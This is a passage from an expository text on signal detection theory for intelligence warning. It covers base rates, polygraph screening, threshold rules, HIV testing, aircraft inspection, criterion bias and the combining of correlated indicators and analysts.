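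The National Research Council also varied accuracy, threshold and base rate separately. With one spy per 1,000 employees and a threshold that catches half the spies, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number of false alarms per spy caught from 545 to 70. With the AUC fixed at 0.90, raising the threshold so that it catches 20 per cent of spies instead of 80 per cent cuts that number from 208 to 20. Raising the base rate from one in 1,000 to one in two cuts it by a factor of about 1,000. The council concluded that the base rate is by far the most important of the three.

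That conclusion is right for the polygraph, but it depends on the ranges the council compared. In the odds formula, a tenfold rise in H/F has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the prior odds. Base rates matter more in practice because they differ by factors of thousands between problems, while real tests differ much less in how well they discriminate.

The National Research Council was at least as worried about the people who passed. It found that many security officials believed passing the polygraph cleared an employee of suspicion. At the strictest threshold in the table, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, or 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent of all employees before the test. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of loyalty, and an agency that relaxed its other precautions because of it could become less safe.

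The council advised against relying on the polygraph for employee screening. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should only start an investigation. In medicine, a doctor can often follow a poor screening test with a more accurate one, but no such second test existed for spies. The Energy Department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but it raises the share of failed tests that come from actual spies only if spies are more common in the smaller group. That is plausible for the posts with the most valuable secrets but hard to verify.

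### Repeated looks

In the polygraph example, an agency tests many people once each. A warning office usually watches a few countries and judges each one repeatedly, which creates just as many opportunities for false alarms. An office that checks one country every month with a false alarm rate of 0.05 will average six false alarms in ten quiet years. If the months are independent, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any quiet year, and only about a 0.2 per cent chance of having none in ten quiet years.

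In practice, scores in successive months are not independent. A military exercise that lasts from March to June can push the score over the criterion four months in a row. The average is still six false alarms in ten years, but they come in clusters separated by long gaps. An office that counts each cluster as one alert will report fewer than six.

To average one false alarm per decade, the office would have to cut its monthly false alarm rate to 1 in 120. For the example detector, that means a criterion of about 2.4 and a hit rate of 35 per cent instead of 64. The problem is worse for automated systems because they check so much activity, nearly all of it harmless. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits systems for detecting computer break-ins, since it may have to be unattainably low before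 most alerts are real.

Looking repeatedly also gives a detector more chances to catch a real event. If preparations for an attack are visible for three months, and the detector has an independent 64 per cent chance of noticing them each month, it will notice them at least once 95 per cent of the time. The independence assumption matters more here, because an enemy who hides well in the first month will probably hide well in the second.

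The case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, shows how much the chance of catching a spy depends on the accuracy of each test. After his arrest, the FBI gave polygraph tests to about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1 per cent of the results remained unresolved. The National Research Council calculated that a test with so few failures would catch 30 per cent of spies if its AUC were 0.90, and 13 per cent if it were 0.80. If Hanssen had taken three independent tests of this kind, his chance of failing at least one would have been about 66 per cent with an AUC of 0.90 and 34 per cent with an AUC of 0.80. Even then, failing would only have put him on a list with many innocent colleagues.

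### How the unit of observation changes the rates

A base rate depends on the unit of time being counted. Suppose the example detector watches one country every month for a century, and the event occurs 12 times, each time in a different year and with one month of visible preparation. The base rate is 1 per cent if a scorer counts months and 12 per cent if the scorer counts years. If the scorer counts years, a year with at least one monthly alert counts as a year with an alert.

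| | Scored by month | Scored by year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,200 | 100 |
| Base rate | 1% | 12% |
| Hit rate | 64% | 79% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 46% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 11% | 19% |

The detector and its alerts are the same in both columns. Scoring by year makes the event look less rare and the alerts more trustworthy, but it also makes the false alarm rate look much higher. The hit rate rises partly through luck, because in about two of the 12 event years the only alert came in a month with no real preparations, and yearly scoring counts it as a hit. A d′ calculated from the yearly rates would be about 0.9 instead of 2. Comparing one office's monthly false alarm rate with another's yearly rate is therefore meaningless, and so is putting a yearly base rate into the formula with monthly values of H and F.

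The definition of the event has a similar effect. The National Research Council learned that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested in the Energy Department's programme had shown a "significant response". All 85 admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk", and examiners then cleared them. If the programme was looking for spies, these were all false alarms, assuming none of the 85 was hiding something worse. Some officials instead counted them as successes and concluded that the test was highly accurate.

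But officials also told the council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, the base rate for infractions is close to 100 per cent, and examiners might have obtained nearly as many admissions by picking 85 employees at random and questioning them hard. Most of the employees who passed would then count as misses. The council pointed out that the programme needed a comparison group of people who had passed the test but whom examiners questioned as if they had failed.

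### Judging a detector whose alerts are mostly false

A low share of true alerts is therefore weak evidence against a detector, just as the Energy Department's perfect share was weak evidence for one. Scorers should compare the share with the base rate. A system that guesses has H equal to F, so its alerts are true exactly as often as the event occurs. If the base rate is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of a guesser's alerts are false, compared with 89 per cent for the example detector. Recipients would probably find both systems frustrating, but an alert from the detector multiplies the odds of the event by 13, while an alert from the guesser leaves them unchanged.

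An office can't defend a long run of false alarms merely by saying that the event is rare, since a guesser could say the same. Nor can it easily tell from its own alerts whether it is doing better than a guesser. There is a 30 per cent chance that ten alerts from the example detector are all false, and a 90 per cent chance for ten alerts from a guesser. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore only three times as likely with a guesser as with the detector, and at one check a month the detector would take about 15 years to produce ten alerts.

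After a single alert from a good detector, an innocent explanation can still be more likely than a real threat. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about hackers, who are a tiny share of a computer system's users. It adds that a firm that ignored alerts for this reason would make its detection system useless. Whether to act on an alert that is probably false depends on how bad a missed threat would be compared with a false alarm.

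## Where to set the alarm: expected-cost and Neyman–Pearson rules

There are three standard rules for choosing the criterion. The expected-cost rule sets it from the base rate and the costs of misses and false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson rule requires only a limit on the false-alarm rate, and the minimax rule minimizes the expected cost at the worst possible base rate.

### The expected-cost rule

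Suppose that, after looking at the evidence, an office puts the probability of the event at *q*. Let C_M, C_H, C_F and C_S be the costs of a miss, a hit, a false alarm and a correct silence. An alert has an expected cost of *q*C_H + (1 − *q*)C_F, and silence has an expected cost of *q*C_M + (1 − *q*)C_S. The alert is cheaper when:

*q*/(1 − *q*) > (C_F − C_S)/(C_M − C_H)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before the evidence, *p*/(1 − *p*), times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Substituting this gives the rule in its usual form. The office should alert when:

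likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (C_F − C_S)/(C_M − C_H)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's 1954 paper on signal detectability. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. The slope is the number of extra hits per extra false alarm, so the office should keep lowering its criterion until the next hit is no longer worth the added false alarms.

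If correct outcomes cost nothing, the rule depends only on the cost ratio R, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The office should then alert whenever the probability *q* is above 1/(1 + R). If R is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Running the same formula backwards gives the cost ratio behind a decision. Grabo thought officials would have dispersed the fleet at Pearl Harbor on a 10 per cent probability of attack. That would have been the right decision if losing the ships at anchor was at least nine times as bad as dispersing them for nothing. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist might order more tests when the probability of breast cancer is above 5 per cent, or above 2 per cent. The first threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second implies that it is 49 times as bad.

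Only differences between costs matter in the full formula. C_M − C_H is the damage that a timely alert would prevent, which may be much less than the cost of the war, because a war is very costly even with good warning. If leaders can do nothing in response to an alert, this difference is zero and no probability of war is high enough to justify issuing one.

### The Neyman–Pearson and minimax rules

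Under the rule that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the office picks the highest false alarm rate it will accept and then maximises the hit rate within that limit. Swets and colleagues describe the same goal without naming the rule, and suggest it for cases where someone can say that a false alarm rate of, for example, 0.10 is acceptable but anything higher is not.

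The best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. If the possible evidence is divided into thin slices, alerting on a slice raises the false alarm rate by the probability of seeing that evidence in a quiet period, and raises the hit rate by the probability of seeing it before an event. The likelihood ratio is therefore the gain in hit rate per unit of false alarm rate, so the office should alert on the slices with the highest ratios until it reaches the permitted false alarm rate.

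For the example detector (d′ = 2), scores near 2.5 are about 20 times more probable before an event than in a quiet period, while scores near 1.5 are only 2.7 times more probable. If the office ignored enough scores near 2.5 to lower its false alarm rate by 0.001, then sounded the alarm on enough scores near 1.5 to bring that rate back up, its hit rate would fall by 0.020 and recover by less than 0.003. Any other departure from the cut-off within the same false alarm limit would also lower the hit rate or, at best, leave it unchanged.

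The minimax rule, which comes from Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, is for an office that knows the costs but has no estimate of the base rate. It chooses the criterion with the lowest worst-case cost. If correct outcomes cost nothing, a given criterion costs F × C_F per case when the event never happens and (1 − H) × C_M when it always happens. Other base rates give a cost in between, so the worst case is the larger of these two numbers. The office minimizes it by choosing the criterion that makes them equal.

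### The rules compared on one detector

Suppose the base rate is 1 per cent, a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and correct outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost per case is then (1 − H) + 0.99F. The expected-cost rule sets the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 99 × 1/100, or 0.99, which the example detector reaches at a score just below 1.

| Rule | Hit rate H | False alarm rate F | Share of alerts that are true | Cost per case |
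|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alert | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Minimax | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.5% | 0.68 |
| Expected cost | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5% | 0.32 |
| Neyman–Pearson, F at most 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.34 |
| Neyman–Pearson, F at most 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Half of alerts true | 0.18 | 0.002 | 50% | 0.82 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 |

Under the rule with the lowest expected cost, 19 in 20 alerts are false, with about 1,580 false alarms and 84 hits in 10,000 cases. Limiting the false-alarm rate F to 0.01 would avoid nearly 1,500 of those false alarms but lose 47 hits, which would cost as much as 4,700 false alarms. Requiring half of all alerts to be correct would reduce a government's expected loss by only 18 per cent compared with having no detector.

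The share of true alerts can be far lower than 5 per cent and still be acceptable. Swets and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. The detector would have produced 5 million false alarms for each bomb found. If searching a bag by hand costs $10, the false alarms would cost $50 million per bomb found, which is probably less than the loss of a full airliner.

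All of these calculations assume that people keep responding to alerts. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials doubted pilots would keep responding to cockpit alarms, and asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep them reacting quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices badly distracted pilots and controllers. Airlines nevertheless commonly ordered warning systems with a specified high hit rate but no specified false-alarm rate.

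This possibility is the best argument for the Neyman–Pearson rule. Suppose leaders got tired of the expected-cost rule's alerts and ignored half of them at random. The cost per case would rise to 0.66, halfway between 0.32 and the cost of never alerting. Under the Neyman–Pearson limit of 0.01, the cost is 0.64 if leaders act on every alert, so that rule would be slightly better. The rule also suits an office with a fixed capacity for alerts. If a president will tolerate one false alarm every two years and the office makes a judgement every week, F can be at most about 0.01, whatever the costs are.

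The Neyman–Pearson rule has another advantage when nobody knows the base rate. An office that can score its evidence can find the criterion that meets its false-alarm limit using only records of quiet periods, which are plentiful. But the choice of limit still implies a judgement about the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Limiting F to 0.01 puts the example detector's threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 14. That threshold is best if a miss is 7 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 1 per cent, or if a miss is 70 times as bad and the base rate is 0.1 per cent. An office that thinks a miss is 100 times as bad and the base rate is near 1 per cent should allow more false alarms.

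The expected-cost rule is better when people can state the stakes at least roughly and have some idea of the base rate, because it lets the criterion change from problem to problem. With a fixed false alarm rate, analysts would tolerate false alarms at the same rate for a border skirmish as for a nuclear attack.

The minimax rule makes most sense against an enemy who knows the criterion and could strike at any time. In this example it guards against a base rate of about 16 per cent, the worst case for this detector, so it alerts in two-thirds of quiet periods, which few governments would tolerate. An office sure that the base rate is no higher than 2 per cent could use a milder version, which here means applying the expected-cost rule with a base rate of 2 per cent.

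### HIV tests and cracks in aircraft wings

Swets and colleagues looked at how organisations had set thresholds in two high-stakes fields, one of which was blood testing for HIV. The tests measure a continuous quantity, the optical density of a treated sample, and each manufacturer had chosen the density that counted as positive. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these choices.

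The tests' thresholds varied a lot. In data from the late 1980s, one widely used test caught 95 per cent of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of uninfected ones. Another test with the same AUC of 0.97 caught 92 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent. Swets and colleagues could not think of a good reason to approve both for the same use.

The manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false positive on donated blood wastes a pint, while a false positive on a person leads to further tests and, in an insurance examination, may have lifelong consequences. Base rates also varied, from an estimated 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the two kinds of error had equal costs, and those costs were the same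 in both groups, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would fall from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors.

The test that flagged 5 per cent of uninfected samples used a threshold of 1.2 everywhere. For low-risk donors, that threshold is right if missing an infected pint is about 2,800 times as bad as throwing away a clean one, which seems plausible. For the clinic visitors, it is right only if a missed infection is no worse than a false positive. That assumption is hard to defend, because a more conclusive test ordinarily follows a positive result.

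The other field was the inspection of aircraft wings for metal fatigue cracks. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses electromagnetic fields. The technicians ranged from some who called almost nothing a crack to others who called almost everything one, with false alarm rates from 0 to almost 1.

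A missed crack in an aircraft wing may kill passengers, while a false alarm only grounds a sound aircraft, which favours a low threshold. But cracks are so rare that a low threshold would ground an unworkable number of aircraft. Swets and colleagues found a few mentions of the expected-cost approach in the materials-testing literature but no case of anyone applying it. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had adopted the formula by the mid-1970s.

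The Air Force also had a problem with discrimination. Average AUC ranged from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55 at the worst, while technicians at the same base had similar scores. These values are rough because the technicians answered only yes or no. Still, the differences between bases suggest that technicians at the weaker bases could have learned from those at the better ones which features of the display mattered.

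### Graded alerts

A warning office can choose responses between silence and a full alert. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several actions of increasing strength available can set two or three thresholds on the same probability scale. American law schools do this with an index based on grades and test scores. They normally admit applicants above one threshold and reject those below a lower one, and a committee reads the files in between more closely.

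The expected-cost rule determines each threshold. Suppose the office in the example can also issue a "watch", which leads the government to collect more intelligence and make a few quiet preparations. A needless watch costs 0.1, a tenth as much as a false alarm. If the event happens during a watch, the damage is 60, compared with 100 without warning and 0 after a full alert.

A watch has a lower expected cost than silence when 0.1(1 − *q*) + 60*q* is less than 100*q*, which holds when the probability *q* is above about 0.25 per cent. A full alert has a lower expected cost than a watch when *q* is above about 1.5 per cent. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 1 per cent. For the example detector, adding the watch reduces the share of quiet periods with a full alert from 16 to 12 per cent, and the cost per case from 0.32 to 0.29.

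The watch produces this saving only if it has its own response. If officials do the same thing at two levels of alarm, there is no basis for deciding where to set the threshold between them.

### How far people move their criteria

In laboratory experiments, people usually change their criterion in the right direction when the base rate or the payoffs change, but by too little. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (1977), Healy and Kubovy told participants a five-digit number and asked whether it was the height of a man or of a woman. Participants adjusted their criterion when the proportion of men changed, but they didn't adjust it when the task was to say whether they had seen a number before. In *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules* (1981), Healy and Kubovy found that the criteria in numerical decisions stayed too close to the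 neutral point, where the evidence is equally probable under both alternatives.

Meyer and Kuchar list similar findings among people who inspect products, read dental images and look for military targets. Psychologists call the pattern "sluggish beta", after beta, the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the criterion.

The effect seems to be larger for payoffs than for probabilities. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 online participants which of two squares contained more dots. Before some trials, participants learned that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Before others, they learned that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The optimal likelihood-ratio threshold is 3 in both cases.

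For one of the two sides, the best criterion after a message about probabilities was 0.76 standard deviations from neutral, and the median participant moved 0.58, about three-quarters of the way. After a message about rewards, the best criterion was 0.69 from neutral, and the median participant moved only 0.19, just over a quarter of the way. The message about probabilities was inaccurate, which complicates that result but not the one for rewards. It implied that the favoured side would be correct on 75 per cent of trials, but the real figure was 66 per cent. Judged by the real odds, participants moved slightly too far, but they received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to discover this.

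People may stop short because they have little to gain by moving the whole way. At the level of discrimination in this experiment, a participant who moved 0.19 instead of 0.69 would have lost only about 3 per cent of the available points. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured how each participant valued money and probabilities in a separate gambling task. Even after allowing for these personal values, the participants' criteria were far from the best ones. The best predictor of a participant's criterion was how steeply their subjective gain rose at the neutral point. People seem to move their criterion when doing so clearly increases their gain, and to stop well before the best position.

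That can't be the whole explanation, because people also shift their criterion too little when errors have serious consequences. In the experiments in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had almost no useful memory evidence, and one kind of error was much worse than the other. They could have avoided the worse error by always giving the safe answer, but most relied on the weak evidence instead. On average, participants made the worse error at least 25 per cent of the time, even with feedback after every trial, and a personal financial penalty did not help much.

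These findings could matter a great deal for warning, where a low base rate calls for a strict criterion but a high cost of misses calls for a lenient one. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that the two effects on the best criterion add up. In the example above they almost cancel, since the odds against the event are 99 to 1 and the cost ratio is 100. If an office adjusted for each by the same fractions as the median participant in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, it would take most of the base rate into account but little of the cost of a miss. Its hit rate would fall from 0.84 to 0.46, and its cost per case would rise from 0.32 to 0.56. Nobody has shown that analysts behave like people counting dots for points, and ratios of 100 are far outside the range of the experiment. Even so, the result is a good reason to calculate the threshold rather than set it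 by feel.

### Who should set the costs

A common objection to the expected-cost rule is that nobody agrees on the costs. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres. A quarter of the directors would discuss reduced life expectancy with patients whose probability of infection was above 15 per cent, while half would wait until it was at least 95 per cent. By the formula for the cost ratio, the first group treated failing to tell an infected patient as almost six times as bad as alarming an uninfected one, while the second treated alarming an uninfected patient as at least 19 times as bad as failing to tell an infected one. Their cost ratios differed by a factor of 100 or more.

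How much this matters depends on the size of the disagreement. Suppose the example office sets its criterion for a cost ratio of 100. If the true ratio is 50 or 200, its costs are only about 9 per cent above the minimum. If the true ratio is 10 or 1,000, its costs are 2.4 times the minimum, and it would do better to ignore the detector and never alert (at a ratio of 10) or always alert (at 1,000). Officials therefore need to agree on the ratio only to within a factor of two or three. An error in the base rate shifts the threshold in the same way as an error in the cost ratio.

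Swets and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that every threshold implies some view of the costs, whether or not anyone states it. Judges, for example, have never said how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent, but each decision to detain or release implies an answer. Stating a cost ratio opens it to criticism, which can lead to a better one. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't help officials choose a ratio, and a minister may have good political reasons not to put a number on a missed attack. In that case, officials could use a table like the one above to choose an acceptable combination of hits and false alarms, then check whether the cost ratio it implies is absurd.

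Policymakers should decide where to set the alarm, because they answer for the consequences of both misses and false alarms. Analysts know how good the evidence is, but they have no special knowledge of what a needless mobilisation would do to the economy or to an alliance. If analysts factor their own view of the costs into an alert, leaders can't tell how much of it is based on the evidence. A leader might then count the cost of a miss twice, by responding strongly to a weak signal that analysts had passed on only because a miss would be so bad.

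The manufacturers' thresholds for the HIV tests also contained a judgement about costs that doctors could not see or change. Swets and colleagues report that one drug company turned down software that would have let doctors set a suitable threshold for their own patients.

But leaders can't inspect every score, so analysts will always have to decide what to pass on. The most workable arrangement is probably for leaders to set the cost ratio before a crisis, and for analysts to apply it and report the probability with each alert. Officials with different cost ratios can then use different thresholds. A naval commander who can disperse ships easily should act on a lower probability than a president deciding whether to mobilise an army.

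## Combining several indicators and analysts

A warning office watches many weak indicators, employs several analysts and may also run a computer model. Combining them can separate signal from noise much better than using any one alone, provided their errors aren't all the same.

### Independent indicators

Two indicators are independent, in the sense needed here, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other once you know whether the event is coming. The probability of seeing both pieces of evidence is then the product of the two separate probabilities, both before an event and in a quiet period. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply:

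odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

If five yes-or-no indicators each have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, each one that is present multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each one that is absent multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the base rate is 1 per cent and three of the five are present, the odds rise by a factor of 43 and the probability to 30 per cent. An analyst who overlooked the two absent indicators would put the probability at 69 per cent.

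For indicators that give a score, suppose that indicator *i* has a mean of 0 in quiet periods and d′ᵢ before an event, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm of its likelihood ratio is d′ᵢ*x*ᵢ − d′ᵢ²/2. Logarithms of ratios add, so the best combined score is the sum of the separate scores, each weighted by its own d′. This sum has a mean of 0 in quiet periods and d′₁² + … + d′ₙ² before an event, and its standard deviation is the square root of that second number. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation gives:

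combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

Five independent indicators, each with a d′ of 1, have a combined d′ of √5, or 2.24, a little better than the example detector's 2. At a false alarm rate of 0.05, one of these indicators catches 26 per cent of events and all five together catch 72 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, an office would need a d′ of about 3.2 to catch 80 per cent of events with half its alerts true, which would take about ten such indicators.

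### Correlated indicators

Few real indicators are independent. Grabo warned that two agencies may be reporting what one informant told both of them, and much of the American case that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories rested on one man. Analysts who share an assumption, such as the belief in 1990 that Iraq was too exhausted to fight, will misread different evidence in the same direction. Figures on AI progress that come from the same few laboratories may also share errors. Even accurate indicators can have a common cause, as when a military exercise sets off troop movements, radio traffic and the requisitioning of transport all at once.

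Good indicators all rise before an attack, and that kind of agreement is harmless. The harmful kind is a tendency to rise and fall together for other reasons, so a scorer has to calculate the correlation separately within quiet periods and within periods before events. Call this correlation ρ, and assume that it is the same for every pair of *n* indicators with equal d′. An approaching event still raises their average score by d′, but the standard deviation of the average is now √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). So:

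combined d′ = d′ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With a d′ of 1 for each indicator, the formula gives these values:

| Number of indicators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.03 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.16 | 1.83 | 1.41 |

If each indicator has a d′ of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, combining any number of them cannot raise d′ above 1.41, the value two independent indicators would reach. The effective number of independent indicators is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of indicators and ρ is their correlation. Five indicators correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to a 1965 work by the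 survey statistician Leslie Kish and cites Clemen and Winkler's 1986 demonstration that correlated forecasts contain less information than their number suggests.

Ignoring the correlation makes an office badly overconfident. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its impact. This squares its likelihood ratio, so a report that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by 36. For five indicators correlated at 0.5, the true likelihood ratio is the cube root of the product of their individual ratios. If that product is 1,000 and the base rate is 1 per cent, an office that ignores the correlation will announce a probability of 91 per cent when the right figure is 9 per cent. The mistake would leave the office's AUC unchanged, so only a check of its calibration would reveal it.

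For two indicators of unequal quality, the best combination has:

combined d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

An office with an indicator of d′ = 1.5 can gain more by adding a weaker independent indicator than a stronger correlated one. Adding an independent indicator with a d′ of 1 would raise the combined d′ to 1.80, while adding one with a d′ of 1.4 that is correlated with the first at 0.9 would leave it at 1.50.

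Correlation between indicators can even improve detection. A calendar of planned military exercises has a d′ of 0 on its own if exercises are equally common before attacks and in quiet periods. But if it is correlated at 0.8 with a troop-movement indicator whose d′ is 1, the two together have a d′ of 1.67, because analysts can subtract the movements due to the exercises. This works only as long as the enemy doesn't use an exercise as cover.

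### Voting rules

Many offices reduce each indicator to a yes or a no and count them. For the five independent indicators with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1, the choice of how many to require has these effects, with the last two columns assuming a base rate of 1 per cent:

| Alert if present | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are true | Best if the cost ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.99 | 0.41 | 2% | 420 to 5,700 |
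| Two of five | 0.91 | 0.08 | 10% | 31 to 420 |
| Three of five | 0.68 | 0.009 | 45% | 2.3 to 31 |
| Four of five | 0.34 | 0.0005 | 88% | 0.17 to 2.3 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.00001 | 99% | 0.013 to 0.17 |

The last column follows from the expected-cost rule. For a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is again a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Two indicators present and three absent give a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one present and four absent give only 0.23. If the base rate were 0.1 per cent, every cost ratio in the column would be about ten times as high, and a government with a cost ratio of 100 should wait for three indicators.

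Requiring all five makes sense only if a false alarm is several times worse than a miss, as it might be for an automatic decision to retaliate. Alerting on any one makes sense when the disaster would be so bad that the government will accept false alarms in two out of every five quiet periods, or when an alert only prompts someone to look more closely.

These figures depend heavily on the indicators being independent. If three of the five come from a single source and are always present or absent together, the three-of-five rule gives an alert exactly when that source does. The hit rate falls from 0.68 to 0.60, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.009 to 0.10. About 6 per cent of alerts would then be true instead of 45 per cent, but the office would still report that three indicators had confirmed each threat.

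### Groups of analysts

The same formulas apply to analysts. If their errors are independent, an ideal group would collect their judgements as numbers and weight each judgement by the analyst's d′. *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making* (Sorkin, Hays and West, 2001) compared real groups with this ideal in a visual detection task. It measured efficiency, the square of the ratio of the group's actual d′ to the ideal d′.

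The groups behaved broadly as the theory predicted, but their efficiency fell as they got larger. Sorkin, Hays and West attributed this to members putting less effort into their own observations, not to a failure to combine them. Five people who each have a d′ of 1 should reach a group d′ of 2.24. If reduced effort lowers each person's d′ to 0.8, the group reaches only 1.79 even when it combines their opinions perfectly, an efficiency of 0.64. If analysts do the same, an office would gain more from scoring each person's judgement separately than from improving its meetings.

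McClelland thought that Sorkin's studies of groups might be especially relevant to intelligence agencies. The groups in those studies probably performed better than such agencies would, though, because an experimenter can give each member separate noise, while analysts in one office read much the same reports. Weighting other people's opinions is also hard. Sorkin (2002) reported to the US Air Force in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* that the correlation, expertise and bias of sources influenced how much weight team members gave them, and that the weights were sometimes wrong.

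*Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* describes an experiment in which group members each saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best under a simple majority and worse under stricter rules, partly because a strict rule wastes information even if the members adjust to it. If a signal is present half the time and both errors are equally serious, one person with a d′ of 1 is right 69 per cent of the time, and a majority of five such people is right 83 per cent of the time. Under a rule of unanimity, the five should vote yes more readily, but even with the best personal criterion the group is right only 78 per cent of the time. If the members reported scores instead of votes, the group could add them up and be right 87 per cent of the time.

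That result is consistent with the voting table, where two of five was the best rule for a cost ratio of 100. The indicators in the table have fixed thresholds, so the office can change its overall caution only by changing how many indicators it requires. People can change their own thresholds. If they don't, the right quorum depends on costs and base rates and may be far from a majority.

### Statistical rules and expert judgement

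An office could also use a formula to combine indicators and analysts' opinions. Swets and colleagues describe statistical prediction rules, which select and weight variables based on past cases with known outcomes. A rule for predicting whether a psychiatric patient will become violent might use prior arrests, age and employment. It can also include human judgement, such as a clinician's opinion on whether the patient is a psychopath. The statistical fitting also reduces the weight of variables that overlap, which people find difficult to do in their heads.

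The best-known comparison of rules with experts is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent.

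One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same evidence. If an expert weighted five independent indicators correctly, but their judgement varied at random from day to day by as much as the evidence does, their d′ would be 1.58 instead of 2.24.

These rules depend above all on past cases, and strategic warning has too few. Nobody can estimate twenty weights from ten attacks. The office can still give every indicator the same weight, which loses little sensitivity. For five independent indicators with d′ values of 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the ideal weights give a combined d′ of 2.18 and equal weights give 2.01. A simple tally is therefore a reasonable rule, as long as the list doesn't contain several versions of the same indicator. An expert will sometimes know a decisive fact that isn't on the list and should be able to override the tally, but the office should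 record each override and score it later.

### A person who receives an alert

In practice, the final decision usually rests with a person who has other information and treats the formula's result as advice. Meyer and Kuchar modelled the simplest version, in which a person looks at some evidence and may also receive an alert from a machine. The person should require less evidence after an alert and more when there is none. The correct ratio between the two likelihood-ratio thresholds depends only on the machine's hit and false alarm rates.

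Even a person who combines a machine's verdict with their own judgment perfectly may gain little. If the person and the machine both have a d′ of 1, they reach about 1.3 together. They could reach 1.41 if the person saw the machine's score instead of just its verdict. Adding a machine with a d′ of 0.5 raises the person's d′ only from 1 to 1.08. If the machine has a d′ of 2, adding the person raises it only to 2.06. These are upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the two have independent information, and in practice they often share some.

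A person who gives a machine's alerts the wrong weight can do worse than the better of the two would alone. Consider a person with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, for an event that is present half the time. Without the machine, the person is right 69 per cent of the time. Giving its alerts the correct weight raises accuracy to 71 per cent. But if the person believes that the machine is right nine times out of ten, accuracy falls to 62 per cent, because the person now lets the alert override good evidence.

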